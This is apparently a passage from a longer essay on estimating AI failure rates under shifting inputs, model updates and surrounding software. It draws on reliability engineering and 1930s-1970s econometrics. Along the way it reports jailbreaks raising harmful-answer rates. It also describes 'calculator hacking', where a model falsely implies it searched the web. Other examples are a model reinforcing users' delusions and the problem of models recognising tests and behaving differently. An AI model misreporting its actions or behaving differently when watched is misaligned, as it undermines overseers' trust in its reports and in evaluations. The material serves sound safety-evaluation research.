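If only the mix of inputs has changed, a developer can correct an old result without new tests by multiplying each input type's measured failure rate by its new share and adding the results. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures will measure an accuracy of about 94%, while one who uses 100 cat pictures and 900 dog pictures will measure 86%. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%, which either tester could have calculated from their own results.

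The correction can be very imprecise when the type that matters was rare in the test. A test of 10,000 inputs with the chatbot's original mix contains only 100 hostile ones. There is a 37% chance that none of them fails, and the reweighted risk estimate would then be close to zero whatever the new hostile share. For a service with 5% hostile inputs, testing 5,000 inputs of each type and weighting the results afterwards gives a standard error about 2.7 times smaller than testing 10,000 inputs in that proportion.

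Reweighting also assumes that each type's failure rate is the same in real use as in the test. If "hostile" covers both bored teenagers and professional attackers, a change in their proportions will change the failure rate for the whole type. Wiesbrock recommends subdividing types until inputs of the same type probably fail at the same rate, but admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically.

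Weighting cannot correct for a type of input that the test left out, because there is no measured failure rate to multiply. If 0.1% of future inputs belong to an untested type, they could add between 0 and 0.001 to the overall risk. The upper figure is about twice the chatbot's total risk at a 5% hostile share. Kaur makes the general point that a test with no failures puts no upper limit on risk under a different distribution of inputs, unless the tester assumes some link between the two distributions.

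Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the queries. This isn't very surprising, because the queries came from ordinary use and the benchmarks imitate attacks. Comparing the benchmarks with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

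### The operational profile

Reliability engineers call the list of inputs and their relative frequencies the operational profile. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, tell testers to select test cases in proportion to these frequencies, so that the failure rate in testing matches the rate in use. Their simplest model has a constant failure rate and applies only if both the software and the profile stay unchanged, as in their example of software permanently installed in a computer terminal. Two other models allow engineers to fix faults but still require an unchanged profile. When a chatbot gets frequent updates and new kinds of user, both the software and the profile change.

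Wiesbrock's proposal, from September 2026, extends the idea to systems such as driverless trains, where nobody could list every situation. Engineers first describe the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, using categories such as track type, weather and signals. They then need a probability for every combination of categories. There are too many combinations to estimate one at a time, so the engineers specify only how common each feature is and how some features depend on others, and algorithms calculate the rest. Testers draw their cases at random from the resulting distribution.

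Operational profiles seem better suited to railways than to chatbots, because railway operators can count signals and rainy days, and test results don't change the weather. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) builds a method for language models on operational profiles, but it uses mixtures of benchmark datasets in place of real profiles and leaves estimating real ones to future work. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) takes an example from that paper's evaluation, in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. Someone whose work is 80% like the first test and 20% like the second could expect about 84% accuracy, and someone with the opposite mix about 62%.

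Usage logs are the obvious source for a profile, but they may contain few examples of important tasks, privacy rules limit what developers can look at, and users report only some of the failures they see. Small logs also leave the weights uncertain. If 10 out of 1,000 logged inputs are hostile, the 95% interval for the hostile share runs from 0.5% to 1.8%, and the chatbot's overall risk could range from about 0.00006 to 0.00019. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) accounts for this kind of uncertainty by using a range of prior beliefs about usage instead of a single one.

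*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends publishing scores weighted for a few typical deployments, along with a separate test for rare, serious failures. That would be more useful than a single average, because a school and a bank send a model very different inputs.

### A different model under the same name

Reweighting can't help if the model begins to respond differently to the same input. Customers of a commercial service may not know this has happened, because the provider can replace the model without changing its name.

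The best-known early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time.

| Share of responses that | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified a number as prime or not | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
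| Directly answered a sensitive question | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered it when a jailbreak was added | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |
| Contained working code and nothing else | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Contained working code once extra text was removed | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critical reply, argues that the study found changes in GPT-4's behaviour but no loss of capability, although many readers concluded that the model was getting worse. The code result supports this, since GPT-4's code improved and failed the stricter test only because of added formatting. The reply also points out that the study's first version asked only about prime numbers. When the critics tried 500 non-primes, they found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version "not prime", so both were about equally bad.

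Chen and colleagues' later version, which has equal numbers of primes and non-primes, still shows a large drop, probably because its non-primes differ from the critics'. The critics excluded numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from a range in which about 95% of non-primes have such a factor. A model that detects small factors and otherwise answers "prime" would score well on the random numbers and badly on the critics' numbers. The measured drift therefore depended on the mix of inputs.

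The distinction between capability and behaviour matters less for a risk estimate than it did in that argument, because a failure rate describes behaviour. GPT-4 directly answered 21 of 100 sensitive questions in March and only 5 of the same 100 in June. That drop is too large to be chance, and the researchers labelled those responses by hand. A risk estimate made in March would have been too high for GPT-4 in June, and probably too low for GPT-3.5.

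Measuring drift requires knowing how much a model varies when nothing has changed. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June, while two runs of the same version differed on 2.8% (March) or 7.0% (June) of answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that none of the drift studies it reviewed, including the source of these GPT-3.5 figures, reported how small a change it could detect. Average scores can also hide changes. GPT-4's accuracy on a medical licensing exam fell by about 4 percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

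Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a larger change in a version of ChatGPT-5 that OpenAI provides to developers. An AI played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 14 conversations. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, as positive behaviour, such as pushing back. In October, the ratio was about the reverse, although the model name was the same.

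Different teams ran the August and October tests, but ChatGPT-4o scored about the same both times, so a difference in method probably doesn't explain the reversal. Fourteen simulated conversations are enough to detect a change this large, but they provide little information about how often real users would encounter either behaviour.

### The software around the model

Users can also get different answers from those seen in testing even when the model hasn't changed. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the ordinary chat window as through the developer interface, although OpenAI describes the developer version as a way to test the chat model. The chat product may add instructions, filters and other software that automated tests don't cover.

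Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. In one, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for much longer inputs on August 5, 2025, which made the answers worse. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the problem more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message to the programming tool go to the wrong type of server.

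Starting on August 25, a configuration error caused some servers to occasionally produce very unlikely text, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The error affected two Opus models until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2. Around the same time, new code for choosing words exposed a compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most likely word. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected other models. It undid the code change for Haiku 3.5 on September 4.

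If the routing fault made each affected request ten times as likely to fail, the overall failure rate would rise by about 7% when 0.8% of requests were affected, which most tests couldn't distinguish from chance. With 16% affected, the rate would be 2.4 times normal. The failures would also be clustered, because once a user's request went to the wrong server, their follow-up requests were likely to go there too.

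Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problem, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's usual practice of trying changes on a small group first did not prevent it either.

A similar episode followed in 2026, when Anthropic traced complaints to three changes in its products (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, April 2026).

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Effect |
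|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | March 4 to April 7 | Users found it less intelligent |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetful and repetitive answers |
| Instruction to keep responses short | April 16 to April 20 | 3% drop on one coding-quality evaluation |

The developer interface was unaffected, so an outside tester using it would have found nothing wrong. The deletion bug got past code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own use of the product, partly because it occurred only in sessions that users had left and returned to. Several weeks of testing found no problem with the instruction to be brief, and the 3% drop appeared only when Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations.

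Both accounts are about the quality of answers and don't measure harmful output. They are good evidence that small changes outside a model can alter its behaviour for weeks before anyone finds the cause, but it's unclear how often such changes weaken a safeguard. Other providers may well have had similar faults without publishing the details.

### Users who learn

People get better at using a system, including people who want it to misbehave. In March 2023, a jailbreak that used a story to cast the model as an amoral chatbot raised GPT-4's rate of direct answers from 21% to 78%. Chen and colleagues took it from a public website, where it was the most popular jailbreak and any user could have copied it.

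Suppose 5% of the chatbot's inputs are hostile, and a tenth of those start to use a trick that works 30% of the time. The failure rate for hostile inputs rises from 1% to 3.9%, and the overall risk rises from 0.00051 to about 0.002, even though neither the model nor the share of hostile inputs has changed. The trick is also a common cause of failures, because everyone who copies it exploits the same weakness.

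When a developer blocks one attack, attackers have a reason to look for another. They give up on attacks that fail and share the ones that work, so tests based on old attacks will tend to underestimate the risk.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* points out that ordinary users work out prompts and routines that suit a particular model, and these can stop working when the model's behaviour changes. An update that lowers the failure rate on a fixed test could therefore raise the failure rate for experienced users, at least until they adapt.

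### Staged release

Developers can deal with many of these problems by releasing a system in stages, starting with a small group of users. The test inputs then come from real use of the product, with all its surrounding software, so developers can measure the operational profile instead of guessing it. They can also stop the rollout before a fault reaches everyone. After the 2026 episode, Anthropic promised more gradual rollouts and longer trial periods for changes that might make Claude less capable.

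An earlier release can also provide test data for the next model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take real conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. Automated graders then count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Because the conversations are realistic, they also give the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

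When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the types of misbehaviour that OpenAI's existing tests also covered, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests, which use prompts that had caused problems before. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Many rates had barely changed, so that assumption was already fairly accurate.

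The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, they also replayed users' conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. If the forecast was still wrong, the error had to come from a difference between the test software and the real product.

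This difference accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. The software around the model therefore mattered more in this study than the change in inputs. The result may not apply to bigger changes in use, because the team compared successive versions of one product and excluded business customers, developers and conversations with attached files.

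For a typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within a single release than between one model and the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. A developer can't assume that a rate measured in the first week will hold for the rest of the release.

Early users may also differ from later ones. If 1% of inputs are hostile in the first stage and 5% after full release, the developer in the earlier example would see about 11 failures per 100,000 uses at first and 51 later. Attackers also have little reason to reveal their best methods while only a few people can use the system. Old conversations can't test new abilities properly, because nobody in them asked the model to use those abilities.

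Every significant update also weakens the evidence from earlier stages. If a developer changes the system weekly and sees 100,000 independent uses without a failure between changes, the 95% upper limit on each version's failure rate is 0.00003 per use, regardless of how many earlier weeks had no failures. Combining the weeks would reduce this limit, but only if the developer assumes that the updates didn't affect the failure rate.

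Rare failures are the hardest to catch. OpenAI audited about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for unknown kinds of misbehaviour and found none. Even if the audit caught every kind that occurred at least ten times, it could only rule out kinds that occur more than about once in 35,000 responses. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in the first million, but a service that later handles 10 million conversations a day would average about one a day.

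## Keynes, Tinbergen and the need for a uniform environment

Economists in the 1930s faced a similar problem. They wanted to know whether relationships measured over past decades would hold in the next one, and they couldn't rerun a country's history to check.

### Tinbergen's equations

In 1930 the League of Nations decided to coordinate research into why economic depressions recur. Pinzón-Fuchs describes how the project developed in *Reconciling Keynes and Tinbergen?*. Gottfried Haberler surveyed the existing theories, and in 1936 the League commissioned Jan Tinbergen, who was already modelling the Dutch economy, to test them against data. Tinbergen's first volume came out in 1939 and used investment in general, house building, and investment in railway rolling stock as its three examples.

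He used multiple regression, which economists then called multiple correlation. In simplified form, his equation for investment is

investment in year t = a + b₁ × profits + b₂ × interest rate + … + residual in year t

The coefficients a, b₁, b₂ and so on are the same every year. The statistician chooses the values that fit the data most closely, and the residual is the part of each year's investment that the factors do not explain.

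### Keynes's conditions

Keynes reviewed the volume for the *Economic Journal* in *Official Papers* (1939). He praised its candour but complained that it had only four pages on the logical problems of applying the method to economic data. He then raised six points, which Tinbergen answered in order in *On a Method of Statistical Business-Cycle Research. A Reply* (1940). The table gives the first five points.

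| Condition | Keynes's objection | Tinbergen's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The list of causes is complete | A missing cause distorts the estimates for the others | Only the important causes have to be on the list |
| All causes are measurable | Government policy, inventions and expectations are not | Outside information can explain unusual residuals, such as a fall in Stockholm house building during a 1933 strike |
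| The factors are independent | Profits affect investment, but investment also affects profits | Each relationship can have its own equation, and factors may be correlated |
| Effects are proportional to causes | This is usually improbable | A straight line is a good approximation over a short range, and graphs can reveal strong curves |
| Time lags and trends have a sound basis | Tinbergen seemed to find his lags by trial and error | Theory fixed the lags where it could, and the best fit decided the rest |

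Keynes's sixth point was about prediction. He wrote that the most important condition is that everything relevant outside the equation should be "uniform and homogeneous over a period of time". A coefficient estimated from forty years of data applies to the next ten only if laws, technology and business habits keep affecting investment in the same way. Tinbergen apparently took his coefficients to be constant for ten years or more, but Keynes, in a letter that Pinzón-Fuchs quotes, saw "no reason at all why they should not be different every year".

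Keynes proposed dividing the period into parts, such as decades, estimating the coefficients separately for each part and seeing whether they roughly agree. Agreement gives some ground for projecting the results forward, though it can't guarantee that the environment will stay the same.

He also noticed a problem that this check can't detect. If a factor hardly varied in the past, the data contain little information about what would happen if it changed sharply. Tinbergen had found that interest rates had only a small effect on investment, but admitted that this might be because they had barely moved. Similarly, if nearly all the conversations in a chatbot test are short, a stable failure rate could still be a poor predictor of failures in conversations ten times as long.

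A developer can apply Keynes's check to a failure rate, p, by comparing the first and second halves of a test, but only if there are failures to compare. If 3,000 trials produce none, the halves look identical, yet 1,500 trials without a failure only limit p to about 0.002. If p had risen from zero to 0.0005 halfway through, the second half would still have had no failures 47% of the time. If p doubles halfway through, so that the halves average 10 and 20 failures, a standard statistical test will still miss the change more often than not.

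Economic data were also often too short for the check. The American investment figures ran from 1919 to 1933, so each half would have had seven or eight years. An equation with six factors and a constant has seven unknowns, so it can generally fit any seven years of data exactly.

### What Tinbergen claimed

Tinbergen replied that he had already split some of his periods, on four pages that Keynes seems to have overlooked. He also said that an economist can draw conclusions about the near future by measuring as exactly as possible how people and firms have reacted in the past, provided there is no reason to think they will soon start to react differently.

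His best argument was that when something does change, an economist can often "localise" the change by working out which equation it affects. A new tariff alters the supply of certain imports at a given price, but not how much of them people would buy at that price, or how prices and production determine income. The economist then re-estimates the supply equation and keeps the others.

Williams and colleagues did much the same when they traced most of the largest errors in OpenAI's forecasts to the test software, which they could then fix without discarding the whole method.

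Tinbergen was less interested in forecasting than in questions such as how the economy would behave if the government invested more in slumps. He thought small changes in structure mattered less for these questions than for forecasts. A developer who compares two filters on the same traffic has a similar advantage, because a change in users will often raise or lower both miss rates together without changing which filter is better. Robert Lucas later objected that a new policy can change how people react, which is a problem for both kinds of comparison.

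Keynes (1940), in *On a Method of Statistical Business-Cycle Research. A Comment*, was not persuaded. He pointed out that Tinbergen judged an equation by how small its residuals were but also relied on the residuals to cover outside events, and important events should make the residuals large. He asked whether seventy statisticians, shut up separately with the same data, would all reach the same result. He called the method "statistical alchemy", but added that Newton had played with alchemy too, so Tinbergen should continue.

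Deciding in advance which events count as outside ones partly answers the objection about residuals. A developer who excludes a week with a server fault from a failure rate should have a rule for doing so that doesn't depend on that week's results. The question about seventy statisticians is harder to answer, because analysts have to make choices that the data don't determine.

Koopmans (1941), in *The Logic of Econometric Business-Cycle Research*, tried to supply the logical account that Keynes had asked for. He argued that data alone can only rule explanations out. Any positive conclusion also depends on premises that the economist brings to the data, and one such premise is that the coefficients are constant. Statisticians can test this premise only against a specific alternative, such as a sudden change at a known date or a gradual drift, because an equation whose coefficients may vary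 in any way can fit any data.

Koopmans gave examples of a sudden change and a gradual one from Tinbergen's work. American prices for capital goods suddenly became less responsive to production in 1923, when the iron and steel industry became a monopoly again. British investment in railway rolling stock gradually became less responsive to several factors over the forty years before 1914. Keynes had picked out rolling stock as a case where the method might well work, so his concern about a changing environment was justified even there. But the evidence came from Tinbergen's graph, which tends to support his view that statisticians can detect such changes.

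The economist Lawrence Klein began rebuilding Tinbergen's American model in 1944. According to Pinzón-Fuchs, Klein thought that a model was valid only for a limited time and place, and that economists should re-estimate it whenever new information arrived. It seems right to treat a failure rate the same way, although frequent updates then leave only a short record to work with.

### Independent factors and independent trials

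Keynes's demand for independent factors differs from the assumption of independent trials, though the two are easy to confuse. His factors were causes, such as profits and profit margins. If two causes are largely the same thing under different names, a regression can't reliably separate their effects, and the coefficients may be absurd.

Tinbergen replied that the factors may be correlated as long as the correlation isn't too strong. He said the residuals must behave like chance and not be systematically related to the factors. He tested this in some of the more important cases, partly by calculating the residuals' serial correlation, the correlation between each year's residual and the next year's.

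A pass/fail test is like a regression with no factors. If a failure scores 1 and a pass scores 0, then

outcome of trial t = p + residual of trial t

The residual is 1 − p for a failure and −p for a pass. Keynes's condition about factors doesn't apply here because the equation has no factors. The trials are independent if the residuals are independent, and a uniform environment means that p is the same for every trial. The standard formulas require both independence and a uniform environment.

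Serial correlation reduces the effective sample size, much as grouping does. Suppose weekly failure rates have a correlation of φ between adjacent weeks and φ^k between weeks k apart. Then n weeks give about as much information about the average rate as n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) independent weeks. If φ is 0.6, a full year of weekly rates gives only as much information as about 13 independent weeks.

### One draw from a joint distribution

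In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) argued that probability theory applies to economic data even when each year depends on the one before. Some economists thought this dependence ruled it out, which he considered too narrow a view of probability. Fifty yearly observations can be treated as a single draw from a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible sequence of fifty values, rather than as fifty independent draws from one population. A statistician can then test hypotheses about that distribution, including how the years depend on one another.

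Haavelmo was right, but we can learn very little from one draw about a distribution that could have any shape. For 100 pass/fail trials, an unrestricted joint distribution has 2^100 − 1 free probabilities, or about 10^30. If the trials are exchangeable, there are 100, and if they are i.i.d., there is one. An analyst who gives up independence therefore has to assume some other structure.

Suppose failures come in runs. Each trial depends only on the one before it, and after a failure the next trial also fails with probability r. If 3,000 trials of a stationary process like this produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on p is 0.001 when the trials are independent, but about 0.01 when r is 0.9. A record without failures contains no information about what happens after a failure, so the developer has to get r from somewhere else.

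Haavelmo also asked which relationships remain true when others change. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can measure very accurately how its top speed depends on the throttle. That is enough for driving the car, but the relationship may fail as soon as any working part changes, whereas the laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold. Haavelmo said such laws have more autonomy, meaning they hold under a wider range of possible changes. He took the idea from Ragnar Frisch, who had described it in a memorandum for a 1938 conference on Tinbergen's work.

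An overall failure rate has little autonomy because it depends on the users, the model and the surrounding software. Suppose 1% of requests are hostile, the model gives a harmful answer to 10% of those and to no others, and a filter misses 5% of the harmful answers. The overall rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00005. If the company switches to a cheaper filter that misses 10% of the same answers, it can calculate the new rate, 0.0001, from the numbers it already has. If it had measured only the overall rate, it would have to measure that rate again with the new filter.

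The separate rates also have limited autonomy, because attackers who learn how the new filter works may send more requests or different ones. Haavelmo called finding autonomous relationships an art that takes intuition and factual knowledge.

A relationship with little autonomy can still look stable for years if nothing disturbs it. Estimates from different periods may therefore agree only because the conditions that matter never changed, which limits Keynes's check. AI developers have an advantage over economists, who mostly have to observe whatever happens. A developer can change one component, rerun the same requests and see which rates change.

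### Unrelated series that look related

People also want to know why a failure rate is rising or falling, and regression can be very misleading here. Keynes had reminded Tinbergen of the statistician Udny Yule's work on spurious correlation. Yule's *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926) compared the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. By the usual formula, the odds against getting such a high correlation by chance from 46 pairs of unrelated numbers are many millions to one. But the formula assumes independent observations, and these were successive years of two series with long downward trends.

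Yule then experimented with three types of series that he knew to be unrelated, making some of them by drawing numbers from a bag. For each type, he calculated 600 correlations between ten-term series. When the terms were independent random numbers, the correlations had a standard deviation of 0.32, about what theory predicts. When the terms were running totals of random numbers, it rose to 0.51. He also made smoother series, whose successive changes were themselves correlated. More than a third of their correlations were above 0.9 or below −0.9, even though the series were unrelated.

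Nearly fifty years later, Granger and Newbold (1974) noted in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* that economists still published regressions with an excellent fit and strongly correlated residuals, although almost every textbook warned against them. They simulated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each with 50 terms, and regressed one series in each pair on the other. Researchers usually treat a coefficient as significant if it is more than about twice its standard error, which should happen by chance in about 5% of cases. *A Companion to Theoretical Econometrics* gives the results.

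| Coefficient divided by its standard error (ignoring sign) | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | 23 |
| 2 to 4 | 24 |
| 4 to 7 | 34 |
| Above 7 | 19 |

So 77 of the 100 unrelated pairs looked related. Longer series don't solve the problem. Johansen's *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series* (2007) credits Yule with showing that correlations between some independent series don't seem to converge as the series get longer. Ventosa-Santaulària's *Spurious Regression* (2009) adds that series with ordinary trends, or with trends that suddenly change, can also produce false relationships.

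Suppose a chatbot's weekly failure rate falls over a year in which the company spends more and more on safety training. The two could easily have a correlation of −0.9, which would be almost no evidence that the training worked. Comparing week-to-week changes is safer, because the steps of a random walk are independent even though its levels aren't. Giving the newly trained model to a random half of users would be better still.

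A failure rate that changes at random is also hard to predict. If it rises or falls by about 10% a week, then after a year it has a 95% chance of being between about a quarter and four times its starting value. Running more trials in the first week would measure the starting value more precisely but would hardly narrow the forecast for the end of the year.

### When the average shifts

Later economists studied which kinds of change damage forecasts most. In *The Implications for Econometric Modelling of Forecast Failure*, Hendry and Doornik (1997) concluded that forecasts fail mainly because of unmodelled shifts in the deterministic part of a model, such as the average around which a variable moves, and that choosing the wrong factors, or too many, matters less. They also found that forecast failure depends only on events in the forecast period, so it can't be predicted from earlier data.

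The Economics Observatory gives a 5% unemployment rate as an example of such an average. If the long-run rate rises to 7%, a model fitted to the old data keeps predicting a return to 5%. Nearly all its errors are then in the same direction, so they don't cancel out over time as random errors would.

Clements and Hendry (2008) point out in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World* that when the distribution of outcomes can change, a well-specified model is not guaranteed to forecast better than a badly specified one, and real causes are not guaranteed to predict better than irrelevant variables. A crude rule that next month will be like this month may forecast better than either model, because its forecasts adjust to the new average almost immediately.

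These findings are about economic models, but they seem to apply directly to a failure rate, which is an average. Suppose a service checks 10,000 uses a week and has a failure rate of 0.1% for 50 weeks, after which the rate jumps to 0.4%. Ten weeks later, the average over the whole record is 0.15%, while the average over the last five weeks is about 0.4%.

Using only recent weeks makes the estimate less precise when nothing has changed. At a steady rate of 0.1%, five weeks contain about 50 failures, which gives a margin of error of about 28% of the estimate. Fifty weeks contain about 500 failures, which reduces the margin to 9%. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, accept that forecasters will use imperfect models and focus on limiting the systematic errors that follow a shift. A safety team could sensibly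 track both the five-week and fifty-week averages and investigate when they diverge. Formal tests for structural breaks make this comparison more rigorous.

A recent average is useful only if failures are common enough to count. If a failure occurs once in a million uses and its rate quadruples, the expected number of failures in 10,000 checks a week rises from 0.01 to 0.04. At the new rate, the first failure would take about 25 weeks on average to appear, and a single failure would be weak evidence that the rate had changed.

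## The Lucas critique and models that recognise a test

Keynes had warned that the conditions behind an equation might change for almost any reason. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas described how government policy can be one of those reasons. People adjust to policy, so a new policy can change the relationships economists use to predict its effects. AI developers face a related problem when a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it.

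### Lucas's argument

Lucas argued that equations estimated from economic data reflect people's decisions, such as how much firms invest or households spend. Those decisions depend on what people expect, and therefore on the policy in force, so a new policy will change the equations.

Economists at the time described the economy with a model of the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y is the state of the economy, x is policy (tax rates, for example), ε is a series of i.i.d. shocks, and θ is the set of coefficients. To compare policies, economists varied x and kept θ fixed. Lucas replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the government's rule for setting policy. A new rule then affects the economy directly through x and indirectly through θ, and the standard method left out the indirect effect.

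Marcellino and Salmon (2002), in *Robust Decision Theory and the Lucas Critique*, give a simple version of the critique. Suppose people respond with strength γ to the policy they expect next year, and each year's policy is on average λ times the previous year's. A regression of their behaviour on current policy will then have a coefficient of γλ. If γ is 0.5 and λ is 0.8, the coefficient is 0.4. If the government starts reversing its measures quickly, so that λ drops to 0.2, the coefficient falls to 0.1, even though γ hasn't changed. A forecast that used the old coefficient would be four times too large.

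Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Ljungqvist (2018), in *Lucas Critique*, calls it a classic fallacy to infer from this pattern that governments could trade one for the other. In Lucas's version, firms produce more when prices rise faster than expected, because they mistake some of the general inflation for higher demand for their own product. Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by 0.5%, and people have long expected 2% inflation. Data from this period will fit the equation

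output gain = 0.5 × inflation − 1

The equation predicts that 6% inflation would raise output by 2%. Output might rise briefly, but once people expect 6%, the constant changes from −1 to −3 and the gain disappears. More data from the years of 2% inflation would only have made the estimate of the old constant more precise.

Old equations can also underestimate the effect of a policy. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how a tax credit affects investment, assuming that firms expect any credit to be permanent. But a temporary credit gives firms a reason to invest before it ends. Lucas calculated that if a credit came and went frequently, introducing it could raise investment by about seven times as much as the standard method predicts. For a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, the ratio was about 4.5. He thought the true ratio would probably be somewhat smaller,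 because firms take time to adjust.

### Accurate forecasts from drifting coefficients

Lucas accepted that the large economic models of the day made good short-term forecasts, so he had to explain how they could also be useless for comparing policies. His answer was that forecasters didn't really keep θ fixed. They ignored data from before 1947, re-estimated their equations often, and adjusted the constants when several recent forecasts had missed in the same direction. This practice resembles a model by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott in which the coefficients follow a random walk:

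θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η(t+1)

The steps η are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². Given today's coefficient, the variance of the coefficient k periods from now is kσ², which has no upper limit as k grows.

Suppose a coefficient is 0.4 today and σ is 0.01 per quarter. Next quarter it has a 95% chance of being between 0.38 and 0.42. After 100 quarters, or 25 years, the 95% range is 0.2 to 0.6, and it keeps widening. A forecaster who re-estimates the coefficient every quarter can be accurate year after year but can't say much about the long-run effect of a policy. A good forecasting record is therefore weak evidence that a model can compare policies.

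Lucas suspected that part of the drift came from people slowly adapting to policy, though he accepted that new technology could also cause it. He also thought some policies would make coefficients jump at once. For example, if the government announces a temporary income tax, people will immediately spend a larger share of their after-tax income because they know their income will recover.

An AI developer that updates its estimate of a failure rate every week is in much the same position. The estimate may predict next week's rate very well, but it is little help in predicting what would happen if the company changed how it monitors users.

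### Goodhart's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, made a similar observation about British monetary policy. Data from the 1960s suggested a stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates, so it seemed the Bank could control the money supply by changing interest rates. In 1971 the authorities removed their limits on bank lending and began to rely more on interest rates. Banks responded by competing harder for deposits, and the money supply grew much faster than the equations had predicted. Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control.

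People now apply Goodhart's law to almost any measure that becomes a target, including test scores. Lucas's argument is closely related, but it applies to any policy that people respond to, whether or not the government is trying to exploit a particular regularity.

### How much the critique has mattered

Few economists dispute Lucas's logic, but the effect he described may not be large enough to matter. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. Many economists may have cited the paper without testing the critique, so the lack of evidence partly reflects what they chose to study.

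Ericsson and Irons also describe a test of the critique and apply it to British money demand, the subject of Goodhart's remark. The test is whether an equation's coefficients stay constant while the behaviour of the policy variable changes. They found evidence against the critique, both in this case and in many studies of other economic relationships. This doesn't necessarily contradict Goodhart, because one equation for money demand can break down while another, with different factors or a different measure of money, remains stable.

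Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, tried to explain why estimated equations often look stable even though the US Federal Reserve has changed its policy rule. He simulated an economy in which the critique is true by construction, because people look ahead and the central bank's rule shifts by about as much as the Federal Reserve's had. He then fitted equations that omit expectations. The coefficients changed, but usually by too little for standard tests to detect, either because the policy shifts were too modest or because the coefficients responded too weakly to them.

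Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, used similar simulations but attributed the apparent stability to a weakness in the tests. Standard tests for a change in coefficients assume that the errors are equally variable before and after, and they often miss a real change when this isn't true. The Federal Reserve's tougher stance on inflation in the early 1980s probably made the whole economy less volatile, which would violate this assumption. After correcting for the difference in variability, Lubik and Surico found that the critique did matter in the US data. This weakens the earlier evidence of stability, though it concerns one unusually large policy change.

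Marcellino and Salmon object on theoretical grounds, arguing that rational people would have allowed for possible policy changes when they first made their plans, so they wouldn't need new plans when a change came. People may also use robust rules, such as always saving a tenth of their income, which work acceptably under many policies instead of perfectly under one. The critique would apply again if the government adopted a policy outside the range people had prepared for. The argument shows that behaviour can stay the same when policy changes, but not how often it does.

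### What recognition does to a failure rate

For an AI model, the equivalent of a change in policy is the move from testing to real use. Suppose a model fails with probability p in real use, recognises a fraction r of tests, and never fails in a test that it recognises. If recognition is unrelated to how risky a test is, the measured failure rate is

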